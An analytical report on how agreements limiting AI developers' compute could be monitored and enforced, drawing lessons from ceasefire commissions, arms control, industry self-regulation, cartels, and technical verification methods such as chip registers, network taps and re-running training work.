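In 1949 Israel signed armistices with Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Syria, and a **Mixed Armistice Commission** supervised each one. Each commission had equal numbers of officers from the two sides and a UN officer as chair. If the members could not agree, they voted, which usually left the decision to the chair. The consultative commissions of arms control treaties had no tie-breaker.

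UN military observers investigated the complaints, and they acted quickly in serious cases. On the night of 14 October 1953, Israeli soldiers killed more than sixty people in Qibya, a village under Jordanian rule. The commission met the next day and found by majority vote that Israel's regular army had carried out the raid. Several days later, Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, was still blaming angry border settlers. The UN's chief observer reported publicly to the Security Council, which censured Israel in November but imposed no penalty.

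The chair's vote made findings possible, but it also exposed the chair to blame. In March 1954 gunmen killed eleven people on an Israeli bus at Scorpion Pass, in the Negev desert. Israel wanted the commission to condemn Jordan. The American chairman, Elmo Hutchison, abstained because he thought the evidence did not show who the killers were. Israel then walked out of the commission. Hutchison was probably right to abstain, but the commission had no way to stop an angry party from leaving.

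The **Joint Military Commission** in Sudan's Nuba Mountains relied much less on votes. Sudan's government and the local branch of the rebel Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed a ceasefire there in January 2002, after Swiss and American mediation. The commission, led by the Norwegian general Jan Erik Wilhelmsen, sent out unarmed patrols made up of a government member, a rebel member and a foreign monitor, so that both sides saw the same evidence. It seems to have settled most complaints locally and without publicity. There appear to be no public figures on how long its investigations took.

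The ceasefire held with very little fighting until a UN mission took over in 2005. The design may partly explain this, but the area was also small, both sides were negotiating a wider peace, and foreign governments wanted the experiment to succeed. War returned to the mountains in 2011, after the commission had left.

Global Observatory's *Achieving a Genuine Ceasefire in Gaza* (2025) explains why a joint body might work better than outsiders alone. If the parties run the commission, they answer for the ceasefire's success or failure and have to solve its problems together. They can also add detail to a vague agreement as gaps appear. The Nuba patrols fit this account well, but the armistice commissions less so, because the two sides often used the meetings to collect condemnations of each other.

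The **OSCE mission in Ukraine** observed violations well but was weak at every step after that. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include both Russia and Ukraine, sent unarmed civilian monitors in 2014. They later watched the ceasefire between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists and published daily reports. In 2017 they counted more than 400,000 violations, most of them single explosions or bursts of fire.

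The mission had a mandate to establish facts, and its leaders understood this to rule out naming the party responsible for a violation. The monitors sometimes came very close to doing so. On 24 January 2015, rockets killed about thirty people in Mariupol. The mission examined the craters and reported the same day that the rockets had come from the east and north-east, from areas the separatists controlled. It did not say who had fired them, though readers could infer it.

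The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* argues that this vagueness made it harder for other governments to impose consequences and let them choose which violations to acknowledge. Western governments mostly condemned the separatists and Russia stressed Ukrainian violations, although criticism from a violator's allies would have carried more weight. The article recommends giving any new mission explicit authority to name violators publicly whenever it can.

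For the monitors in Ukraine, attribution was only part of the problem. A joint centre of Ukrainian and Russian officers was supposed to follow up on violations and arrange local truces, but the Russian officers left in December 2017. After that, it was even less likely that anyone would act on the monitors' reports. *Presence without Power*, a study of the mission by the Berlin think tank GPPi, points out that monitoring a ceasefire is fundamentally different from peacekeeping or enforcing peace. The monitors could not have stopped Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, however clear their reports were. The mission closed soon afterwards because Russia refused to extend its mandate.

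The **mechanism for the 2024 Israel–Lebanon ceasefire** had more powerful members. The ceasefire began on 27 November 2024, after more than a year of fighting between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. An American general chaired the mechanism, and France, Israel, Lebanon and the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon also took part, but Hezbollah did not. Either government could report a suspected violation, and the Lebanese army was expected to search for and remove Hezbollah's weapons. The agreement set no deadline for an investigation, and the mechanism did not publish findings in its first year.

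Israel often did not wait for the monitoring mechanism's judgment. It accused Hezbollah of rearming and kept bombing what it described as Hezbollah targets. The agreement preserved both countries' right of self-defence, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Israel kept full freedom of military action. By the agreement's first anniversary, UN peacekeepers had publicly reported about 10,000 Israeli violations of Lebanese airspace and territory. In practice, Israel decided for itself whether the other side had broken the agreement and imposed the punishment, so the mechanism's judgment hardly mattered.

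Ceasefire monitors who investigate properly can still become slower and disclose less. *To Aid South Sudan's Cease-fire, Increase Transparency*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), examines the data that South Sudan's monitors published between April 2014 and August 2018, when they took longer and longer to complete their investigations. After a new peace agreement in September 2018, their reports disclosed only some details of the violence that followed. This matters because, as USIP argues elsewhere, flawed monitoring may leave the parties trusting each other less than before.

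### Does monitoring make ceasefires last?

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945, because case studies can't show whether a ceasefire would have lasted without its monitors. Her book *Peace Time* found that strong agreements markedly lowered the risk of another war. Measures that seemed to help included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes. In later work on civil wars, she estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half.

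Clayton and Sticher studied written ceasefires in civil wars between 1990 and 2019, with 190 in their main sample. They sorted the agreements into three classes and estimated how quickly ceasefires in each class ended. They counted a ceasefire as over when battle deaths passed 25 or when the parties replaced it with a new one. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) gives the detailed estimates. The percentages in the last two columns below are calculated from its coefficients and compare the rate at which ceasefires in each class ended with the rate for the most basic class.

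| Class of ceasefire | Over within three months, if one battle death ends it | Rate of ending (25 deaths or replacement) | Rate of ending (25 deaths only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessation of hostilities: lacks the provisions below | Almost 70% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Preliminary: has compliance mechanisms | About 50% | 52% lower | 50% lower |
| Definitive: has terms on demobilisation and on the issue the war was about | About 30% | 71% lower | 57% lower |

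The last column, which counts only endings through violence, is the most useful for judging breaches. About half of the 147 endings in the main sample occurred because a new ceasefire replaced the old one, which is often a sign of progress. When only violent endings were counted, agreements with compliance mechanisms still ended at about half the rate of agreements without them.

"Compliance mechanisms" covers more than monitoring, so Sticher also tested monitoring provisions alone. Among ceasefires that were not definitive, those with monitoring ended at a rate 56% lower than those without. Among definitive ceasefires, those with monitoring ended at a rate about 80% higher. Monitoring probably didn't cause the higher rate. Sticher suspects a selection effect, in which parties to the most difficult conflicts write monitoring into the ceasefire itself, while others leave it to a general committee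 under the peace agreement.

Sending monitors mainly to the ceasefires most likely to fail can hide the benefit of monitoring. Suppose that monitors halve the risk of failure, but governments send them only where the risk is 80% and never where it is 40%. Ceasefires would then fail 40% of the time with or without monitors. Fortna found that states usually invest more in the hardest cases, and she controlled for how decisively a war had ended, how costly it had been and how strong the two sides were. If the monitored ceasefires were also harder to maintain in ways she didn't control for, her estimates of the benefit may be too low.

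The bias could also run the other way, because a party that means to comply has less to fear from monitors and may accept them more readily. No dataset measures intentions well. Unlike Fortna, Sticher finds no clear effect of peacekeeping, but Sticher's models include it only as a background factor. On balance, the evidence suggests that agreements with monitoring and a forum for settling disputes work better than bare promises, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes. USIP's *After the Agreement*, which examines oversight bodies in Sierra Leone, Indonesia, Sudan and South Sudan, says that relatively little is known about why such bodies succeed.

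### Keeping small violations small

Ceasefires need some tolerance for violations, as the table's column for a single death shows. If one death had ended each agreement, more than two thirds of the barest ceasefires would have ended within three months. Arms control treaties give less guidance here, because a state rarely builds a forbidden radar by accident. An agreement that covers daily operations, such as a limit on compute, is likely to produce many small breaches. The sample compute clause allows for them with its 5% tolerance.

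Ceasefires also rely on local commanders, who may have a direct telephone line to the other side so that they can ask about a shot before anyone returns fire. The United Nations describes coordination zones, in which forces must announce their movements in advance. For example, the 1991 military agreement between Morocco and the Polisario Front, Western Sahara's independence movement, bars exercises in parts of the territory unless the UN mission has been notified. Advance notice lets monitors recognize innocent movements and concentrate on those that nobody announced.

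Monitors find it harder to establish whether a violation was an accident than whether it happened. They can look at its scale, the orders behind it and what the commander did next. If a commander reports his own soldier's shot within the hour and opens his logbook, the other side has some reason to believe it was an accident. The tenth such accident in a month is less believable, because a party that wants to gain ground quietly will do it in steps small enough to excuse. Monitors therefore need to record minor incidents, even those too small to punish.

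Such tolerance depends on a rule that a party must take its complaint to the joint body before it retaliates. The Lebanon agreement had a joint body, but Israel read the agreement's right of self-defence as broad enough to let it act first. The parties also need a way to keep talking while the facts are in dispute. Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas managed this at the end of their war. The data Sticher used record only four deadly clashes between them from July 2015 to November 2016, and she judges that at least two were probably local reactions to army operations. In the last clash, on 16 November 2016, two guerrillas died. The FARC said they were heading to a demobilisation zone, while the army said they were 69 kilometres from one and involved in crime. The two sides still signed their revised peace agreement later that month.

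## How do companies differ from states as parties to an agreement?

Arms control treaties and ceasefires bind governments and armed groups, which no court can reliably force to comply. Companies are subject to courts, and they also have owners who can sell, employees who can quit and suppliers who can stop delivering. Some of these differences would make cheating easier to deter among AI developers than among states, and others would make it harder.

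### Courts instead of armies

Legal enforcement makes a breach by a company easier to deter than one by a state. When North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites in 1993, nobody could make it open them. A developer that had promised access in a binding contract would find it harder to refuse. The other parties could ask a court, or an arbitrator (a private judge whose decision the parties agree in advance to accept), to order the developer to hand over the records. In American lawsuits, each side can also demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. A company that defies a court order risks fines and the seizure of its assets.

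Regulators can act even where no contract exists. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's false public promises as deception of consumers, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay it $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy settlement. The main weakness of legal enforcement is that it can be slow, as the seven years between the settlement and the penalty suggest. A judge may need only days to order a company to stop something if the evidence is strong, but a ruling that comes two years after a forbidden training run cannot undo the training.

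Companies can't respond to a breach with force, the most frightening penalty, so cheating is somewhat harder to deter but a false accusation is less dangerous. Israel could bomb what it took to be a violation in Lebanon without waiting for the monitors, but a developer that suspects a rival can only sue, complain, withdraw or stop complying itself. The last option is the most tempting because it costs nothing and may bring in money. An agreement between developers is therefore more likely to end with everyone quietly speeding up again than with a confrontation.

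### Owners, directors and employees

Companies change hands far more often than states break up. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in four new countries, and by the following May all four had signed a protocol taking over its duties under the START I treaty. A company's lawyers, by contrast, can arrange a sale so that the buyer doesn't take on the company's duties. Someone who buys a company's shares gets the company with its contracts, but someone who buys only its chips and model weights usually doesn't take on the contracts, which remain with a seller that may have no assets left. In bankruptcy, American law lets a failing company abandon many of its contracts, and the other parties must then make claims alongside its other creditors.

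A buyer may be able to take over an AI developer's work without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its chief executive, and paid about $650 million, mainly for the right to use Inflection's models. Inflection was one of the first seven companies to sign the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in 2023. Microsoft had also signed, so little changed. If a company that hadn't signed had hired the staff instead, they could have continued their research without the commitments.

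Changes of ownership make a breach harder to deter. Drafters could reduce this problem by forbidding each party to transfer its model weights, a large block of chips or most of its research staff to anyone who has not joined the agreement. They could also have each parent company sign alongside its AI subsidiary.

Directors' duties to shareholders can work for or against an agreement. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts give directors wide latitude to keep a costly promise if they think it serves the company in the long run. But directors can usually also break a contract and pay the damages, which lawyers call efficient breach. A penalty that clearly exceeds the gain from a breach should work better on a company than on a state, because a board can compare two sums of money, while a government has to weigh its security and prestige, which have no price.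 However, the penalty would have to be very large if the gain were a lead in a technology as valuable as AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives their boards more room to accept limits, but only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the two. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so an agreement would depend heavily on his view of it.

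A company's employees can move to a rival, and in California, where most of the leading developers are based, courts won't enforce a contract that forbids it. This helps deter breaches because a large secret training run needs many engineers, any of whom might be working for another party to the agreement within months. Confidentiality agreements limit what they may say, so the parties would need to agree on exceptions. Anthropic already has some in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former staff from raising safety concerns.

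Staff mobility also makes it harder for an honest party to stay in the agreement. It would bind the developer but not its researchers, so those who want to build the most capable models may leave for a developer that hasn't accepted a limit, or start their own company, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

### Suppliers who can refuse to deliver

The nuclear powers build most of their own missiles, but AI developers depend on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, Nvidia designs many of them, and several developers rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Losing such a supplier can badly damage a company. In 2020 new American export rules led TSMC to stop making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei was the world's largest smartphone seller in mid-2020 but had dropped out of the top five by mid-2021.

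A supplier's threat to stop deliveries could deter a breach more than anything a treaty partner can usually threaten short of force. But a developer can keep using the chips it already has, and Google designs its own. Suppliers also have financial interests in the developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, while Nvidia would be turning away one of its largest customers. TSMC gave up Huawei's orders because a government required it to, but a private agreement would bind suppliers only if they signed it too, and a joint refusal to supply a competitor raises antitrust problems.

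### Government orders and foreign companies

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own laws to justify violating a treaty. American contract law, however, generally excuses a company from keeping a promise when a government order makes doing so impracticable.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of their other contracts, and it protects them from paying damages as a result. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because the government wanted military production to come first. Eastern sued, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million. In 1976 an appeals court overturned the verdict and held that the protection could apply even when officials had made the request informally.

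Suppose the Pentagon orders a developer to carry out a training run for a military model that would put the developer over its compute ceiling. The other parties probably couldn't collect damages, and if the order is secret they may not learn why the developer broke the ceiling. A developer that wanted to escape the ceiling might encourage officials to issue such an order. Such orders make breaches harder to deter, and no contract can fix this completely, because a contract between companies cannot override the law. But the parties could agree that the developer would tell the others about the order as far as the law allowed and exceed the ceiling by no more than the order required, and that the others could raise their own ceilings by the same amount. If the auditor could not confirm that a valid order existed, the others could treat the excess as an ordinary breach.

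Arbitration is a better choice than litigation for an agreement between companies in different countries. A Chinese court will seldom enforce an American court's judgment, but China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention of 1958, whose more than 170 member countries undertake to enforce each other's arbitration awards with limited exceptions. Getting evidence would be harder. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission, and a Chinese developer might cite it to withhold its computing logs from an arbitrator too. An American developer could also be unable to hand over its logs if its government classified them. The parties have no claim in any court against a company that never signed the agreement.

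### A pledge that its author could rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that more capable models would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause.

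Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The company had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

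People disagree about how firm the pledge was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent protection. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, insists that Anthropic employees had never described the pledge as depending on what other companies did. Both accounts can be true, because Williams and Freund also say Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct it.

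Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. But nobody could hold the company to the old wording, because no one else was a party to the policy. The current rules are much the same in this respect. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version but may wait until the day the change takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, and one reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted risk reports.

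Version 3.4 also includes promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that could do the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. These promises are closer to an agreement, but no competitor has committed to anything in return, and Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions are met.

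If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had instead made the same pledge in a contract that they could change only unanimously, Anthropic would have had to persuade the other two or give notice and leave. During a notice period of, say, six months, the others could have asked for its reasons and prepared for its departure. A contract would also have addressed part of Anthropic's complaint about competitors, since it would have bound Google and OpenAI too.

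If every party must consent to a change, a single party can keep a badly drawn threshold in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by letting members change technical details through an easier procedure than the one for amending their basic duties. A compute agreement could do the same for its counting rules. It should also have someone other than the party bound by a threshold judge whether it has been reached. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause.

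### Binding arbitration in the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Engineers working for the Accord inspected the factories and published what they found. The brands had to require repairs at their suppliers' factories, help make the repairs affordable, and stop buying from factories that refused.

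Disputes went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and courts in the losing company's home country could enforce the award.

Two global unions, IndustriALL and UNI, used this procedure against two brands in 2016. They claimed that the brands had not made their suppliers fix hazards in time and had not ensured that the factories could afford the work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) confirms that both cases ended in settlements. The first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018. According to IndustriALL, the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories,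 or about $13,000 per factory, and $300,000 to a fund for supporting workers. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that both brands had met all the terms by July 2018, and the tribunal closed the cases.

These were the first arbitrations under the Accord, according to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). They show that companies will accept binding arbitration and pay when someone invokes it. Their value as a deterrent is less certain. The tribunal kept the brands' names confidential, as Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* explains, so the two brands' reputations suffered little. Both cases settled, so the other brands got no ruling on how quickly they had to act. The cases also took more than a year, which is tolerable for fitting fire doors but too slow for a training run that lasts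 a month.

The fact that unions brought the complaints probably mattered. A union doesn't sell clothes and loses nothing if its own conduct is scrutinized, whereas a brand that accused another brand might expect an accusation in return. Even so, the unions relied on lawyers who worked for free. AI developers' agreements might make more use of arbitration if an auditor or another body outside the industry could bring cases and had funding set aside to pay for them.

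### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They gave it no power to fine anyone, so it relies on inspections and on utilities' chief executives, insurers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to act on the results.

Around 2010, an inspection team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying a plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. INPO inspected each site every two years and graded it from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An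 executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant would shut down, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

The utilities' mutual insurance company could also see the grades, and it charged plants with the best grades less. Membership of INPO was voluntary, but the insurer required its customers to belong or show equivalent oversight, so a utility that left could have lost its cover. If INPO found serious problems, it told the NRC, which could close a plant.

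The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together. From 1984 INPO reported serious problems there, including operators asleep on duty, and found the owner's responses inadequate. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several of the company's leaders lost their jobs in 1988. Resolving the case took more than three years and a regulator's intervention, but other utilities took INPO seriously afterwards.

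The industry's record since then has been good. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that American reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. The country has had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

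Taylor and Wolak offer two reasons why banks have nothing similar. First, a nuclear accident anywhere can lead a government to close every reactor, since there are other ways to make electricity. One utility executive told his peers that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee". Governments can't close the whole financial sector, so a bank has less to fear from another bank's recklessness. Second, regulators limited what a nuclear plant could earn, so its owner had little to gain by cutting corners.

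Newcomers may not feel the same dependence. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully. Most of these companies have never run a reactor, so they have not seen INPO's benefits firsthand.

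### Self-assessment in the chemical industry

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American chemical trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required all its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

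The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no results for them to achieve. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

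King and Lenox used this to test whether peer pressure and shared values are enough without penalties. They compared the emissions of plants whose owners belonged to the programme with those of plants whose owners didn't. In one statistical model, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In a second model, which allowed for lasting differences between the companies, membership had no clear effect in either direction. They concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

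One weakness of the comparison is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the worst problems joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also object that the second model depended on the few plants that had changed status and on poor data about output. Their own study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but it wouldn't directly change emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana.

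They still found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for plant size, was 7% to 9% higher than comparable non-members'. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining offset more than a year of the average decline. The method assumes that a company's plants don't learn from one another, which is doubtful, but two studies with different methods found no benefit.

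The association later replaced the codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The results above therefore apply to the original design. A compute agreement would resemble that design if each developer counted its own FLOP and sent the others a signed letter.

### How long cartels last

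A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to raise prices or limit output. It is usually illegal, so its members can't go to court when one of them cheats. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a research review by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels lasted about five years on average, with averages in different studies ranging from 3.7 to 7.5 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others survived for more than ten.

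Cheating ended some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors, and the need to adjust the agreement when the market changed, were bigger problems. In a later study of international cartels, they found that those with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to fall apart, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart. Retaliation may not have been the cause, because a cartel already in trouble has more cheats to punish.

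The producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, had such a plan in the early 1990s. They reported their sales to one another every month, and a company that sold more than its share was supposed to buy from those that had sold less. The cartel ended in 1995 after Mark Whitacre, an executive at one of the companies, secretly recorded its meetings for the FBI. Like the lysine producers' plan, the deduction rule in the sample compute clause would let the parties correct a small excess without a dispute.

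These studies are limited because researchers know mainly about the cartels that authorities caught. Cartels are also only loosely comparable to AI developers. A cartel raises its members' profits, while a limit on compute may reduce developers' sales. A lawful and public agreement could also use auditors and courts, which a cartel cannot. The evidence is most useful as a warning that even companies with a strong shared interest in an agreement often fail to renegotiate it when circumstances change, which in AI happens every few months.

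### What would carry over to AI developers

The Accord and INPO relied on inspectors who didn't work for the company being inspected, while Responsible Care did not. This is the feature AI developers could copy most easily, because the signatories of the White House Accord have already agreed to hire external auditors. It would be better for the parties to choose the auditor jointly, because a company that hires its own auditor can also replace it.

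Under both agreements, outsiders could also penalize a member after a bad finding. The brands faced arbitrators and courts, and the utilities faced the NRC and their insurer. Developers could agree to arbitration simply by signing a contract. But no American regulator appears to have the power to shut down a frontier model as the NRC can shut down a reactor, and developers don't depend on a single insurer. Peer pressure among half a dozen chief executives might be strong, but it might not be enough on its own, because at Peach Bottom pressure from the whole industry needed a regulator's order to back it up.

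The utilities' shared fate is the hardest condition to reproduce. A serious AI accident might bring strict rules for every developer, so each has some reason to care about the others' conduct. But the companies sell competing products, and nobody caps their profits. A developer that secretly trains a better model can expect to win customers from all the others, whereas a utility couldn't take its neighbour's customers by running its reactor carelessly. In this respect AI developers look more like the banks Taylor and Wolak discuss than like the nuclear industry.

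An agreement with few parties is easier to negotiate and monitor, but each departure is more serious. An agreement among 200 clothing brands can continue if one leaves, but if one of five leading AI developers leaves, or a developer that never joined catches up, the remaining parties may decide that their restraint no longer achieves anything. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance on how to admit newcomers and how to adjust the ceilings when an outsider gets close.

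## How could a breach be detected?

A developer could break a compute ceiling by misreporting what its known chips did, or by using chips the other parties don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore has inspectors check that declared work was what the developer says it was, check that the known data centres did nothing else, and look for undeclared data centres.

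Most research on detecting breaches assumes that the violator is a government with an intelligence service to help it hide. Companies should be easier to check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to one of the main studies, notes that some of the tools would be overkill for domestic companies, which tend to be less willing to break laws.

### Where are the chips?

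A chip register records the location and owner of every AI chip from the factory onwards. Such a register is feasible because production depends on very few companies, including TSMC and the only three firms that make the fast memory used with the most advanced chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect tracking of new chips to stay workable for years.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Epoch matched 15% of the total to particular data centres, but it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may have no traceable owner, which is ten times the number in the 100,000-chip training run described earlier.

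A register also can't show who is using a chip, which matters because several developers rent theirs. A cloud provider's bills show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so an auditor can get a count that doesn't come from the developer. But the bills don't show what the chips were used for, and they leave out chips rented through an affiliate or from a provider outside the agreement. Google is both a cloud provider and a developer, so its records of its own chip use wouldn't be independent.

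Satellites can help find undeclared sites. Researchers often measure a site's computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, while smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all those below. They warn that deliberate concealment might hide larger sites too. Electricity records can narrow the search but can't single out an undeclared site, because several hundred known data centres use more than 10 megawatts, and so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines.

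### What did the chips do?

Once auditors know where the chips are, they would naturally start with the developer's own job records, which show what ran on which chips and for how long. They then need a way to check whether the records are true.

Power meters offer a rough check on what developers report. If a developer reports that a hall of chips stood idle while the meter showed full load, the auditor has reason to question the report. It is much harder to tell from power alone whether busy chips were training a model or answering customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this difficult if the developer is determined to cheat, but think it could work if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind of job looks like.

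Network measurements are more informative, because chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data. A network tap copies this traffic so that an auditor can compare it with the declared job. The parties could also limit the traffic. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else, which is enough to send out a model's answers but not to join a large training run. New methods of training across distant sites may make this limit less effective. The limit also would not help enforce part (b) of the sample compute clause, because AI agents that carry out research use inference, which the slow connection allows.

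A chip, or a secure processor attached to it, could also log the chip's activity and sign the log with a secret digital key. How quickly the chip responds to signals from servers in known places could show roughly where it is. Anyone who extracted the key could forge this evidence, and MIRI's guide says that current chips aren't built to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing so.

The most direct test is to repeat some of the work. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. The auditor picks an interval at random, starts from the saved copy, runs the declared code on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the next copy. Small differences are normal, because chips don't always round numbers the same way. Suppose a developer logs a quarter's work in 1,000 equal pieces, and 100 of them are false. An auditor who repeats 30 pieces, using 3% of the original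 computation, has about a 96% chance of picking at least one false piece. If only ten are false, the chance falls to about 26%. Re-running also can't expose work that the developer never logged.

The table puts together the estimates of Scher and Thiergart and of Baker and colleagues on how soon the parties could use each method.

| Method | How soon? |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Immediately, given physical access |
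| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Soon, with relatively little preparation |
| Limits on data traffic between groups of chips | Probably soon, since they need only minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, plus the time to install it |
| Network taps | No date; engineers still have to design suitable devices or identify existing ones |
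| Power sensors for compute accounting | No date; technical problems remain unsolved |
| Re-running declared work | No date; it needs a computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Secure logs inside the chips | No date; it needs new designs, and owners may have to replace older chips |

Scher and Thiergart add that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research and development. Baker and colleagues, whose paper had not yet been peer reviewed, expect that cheats will be able to get around the chip-based and device-based methods until that research is done. Some of it has started. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo's business is building such tools, so its optimism needs some discounting. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test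 site where a government-funded team attacks the verification tools and publishes the results. Those results should be quite informative because they include the failures.

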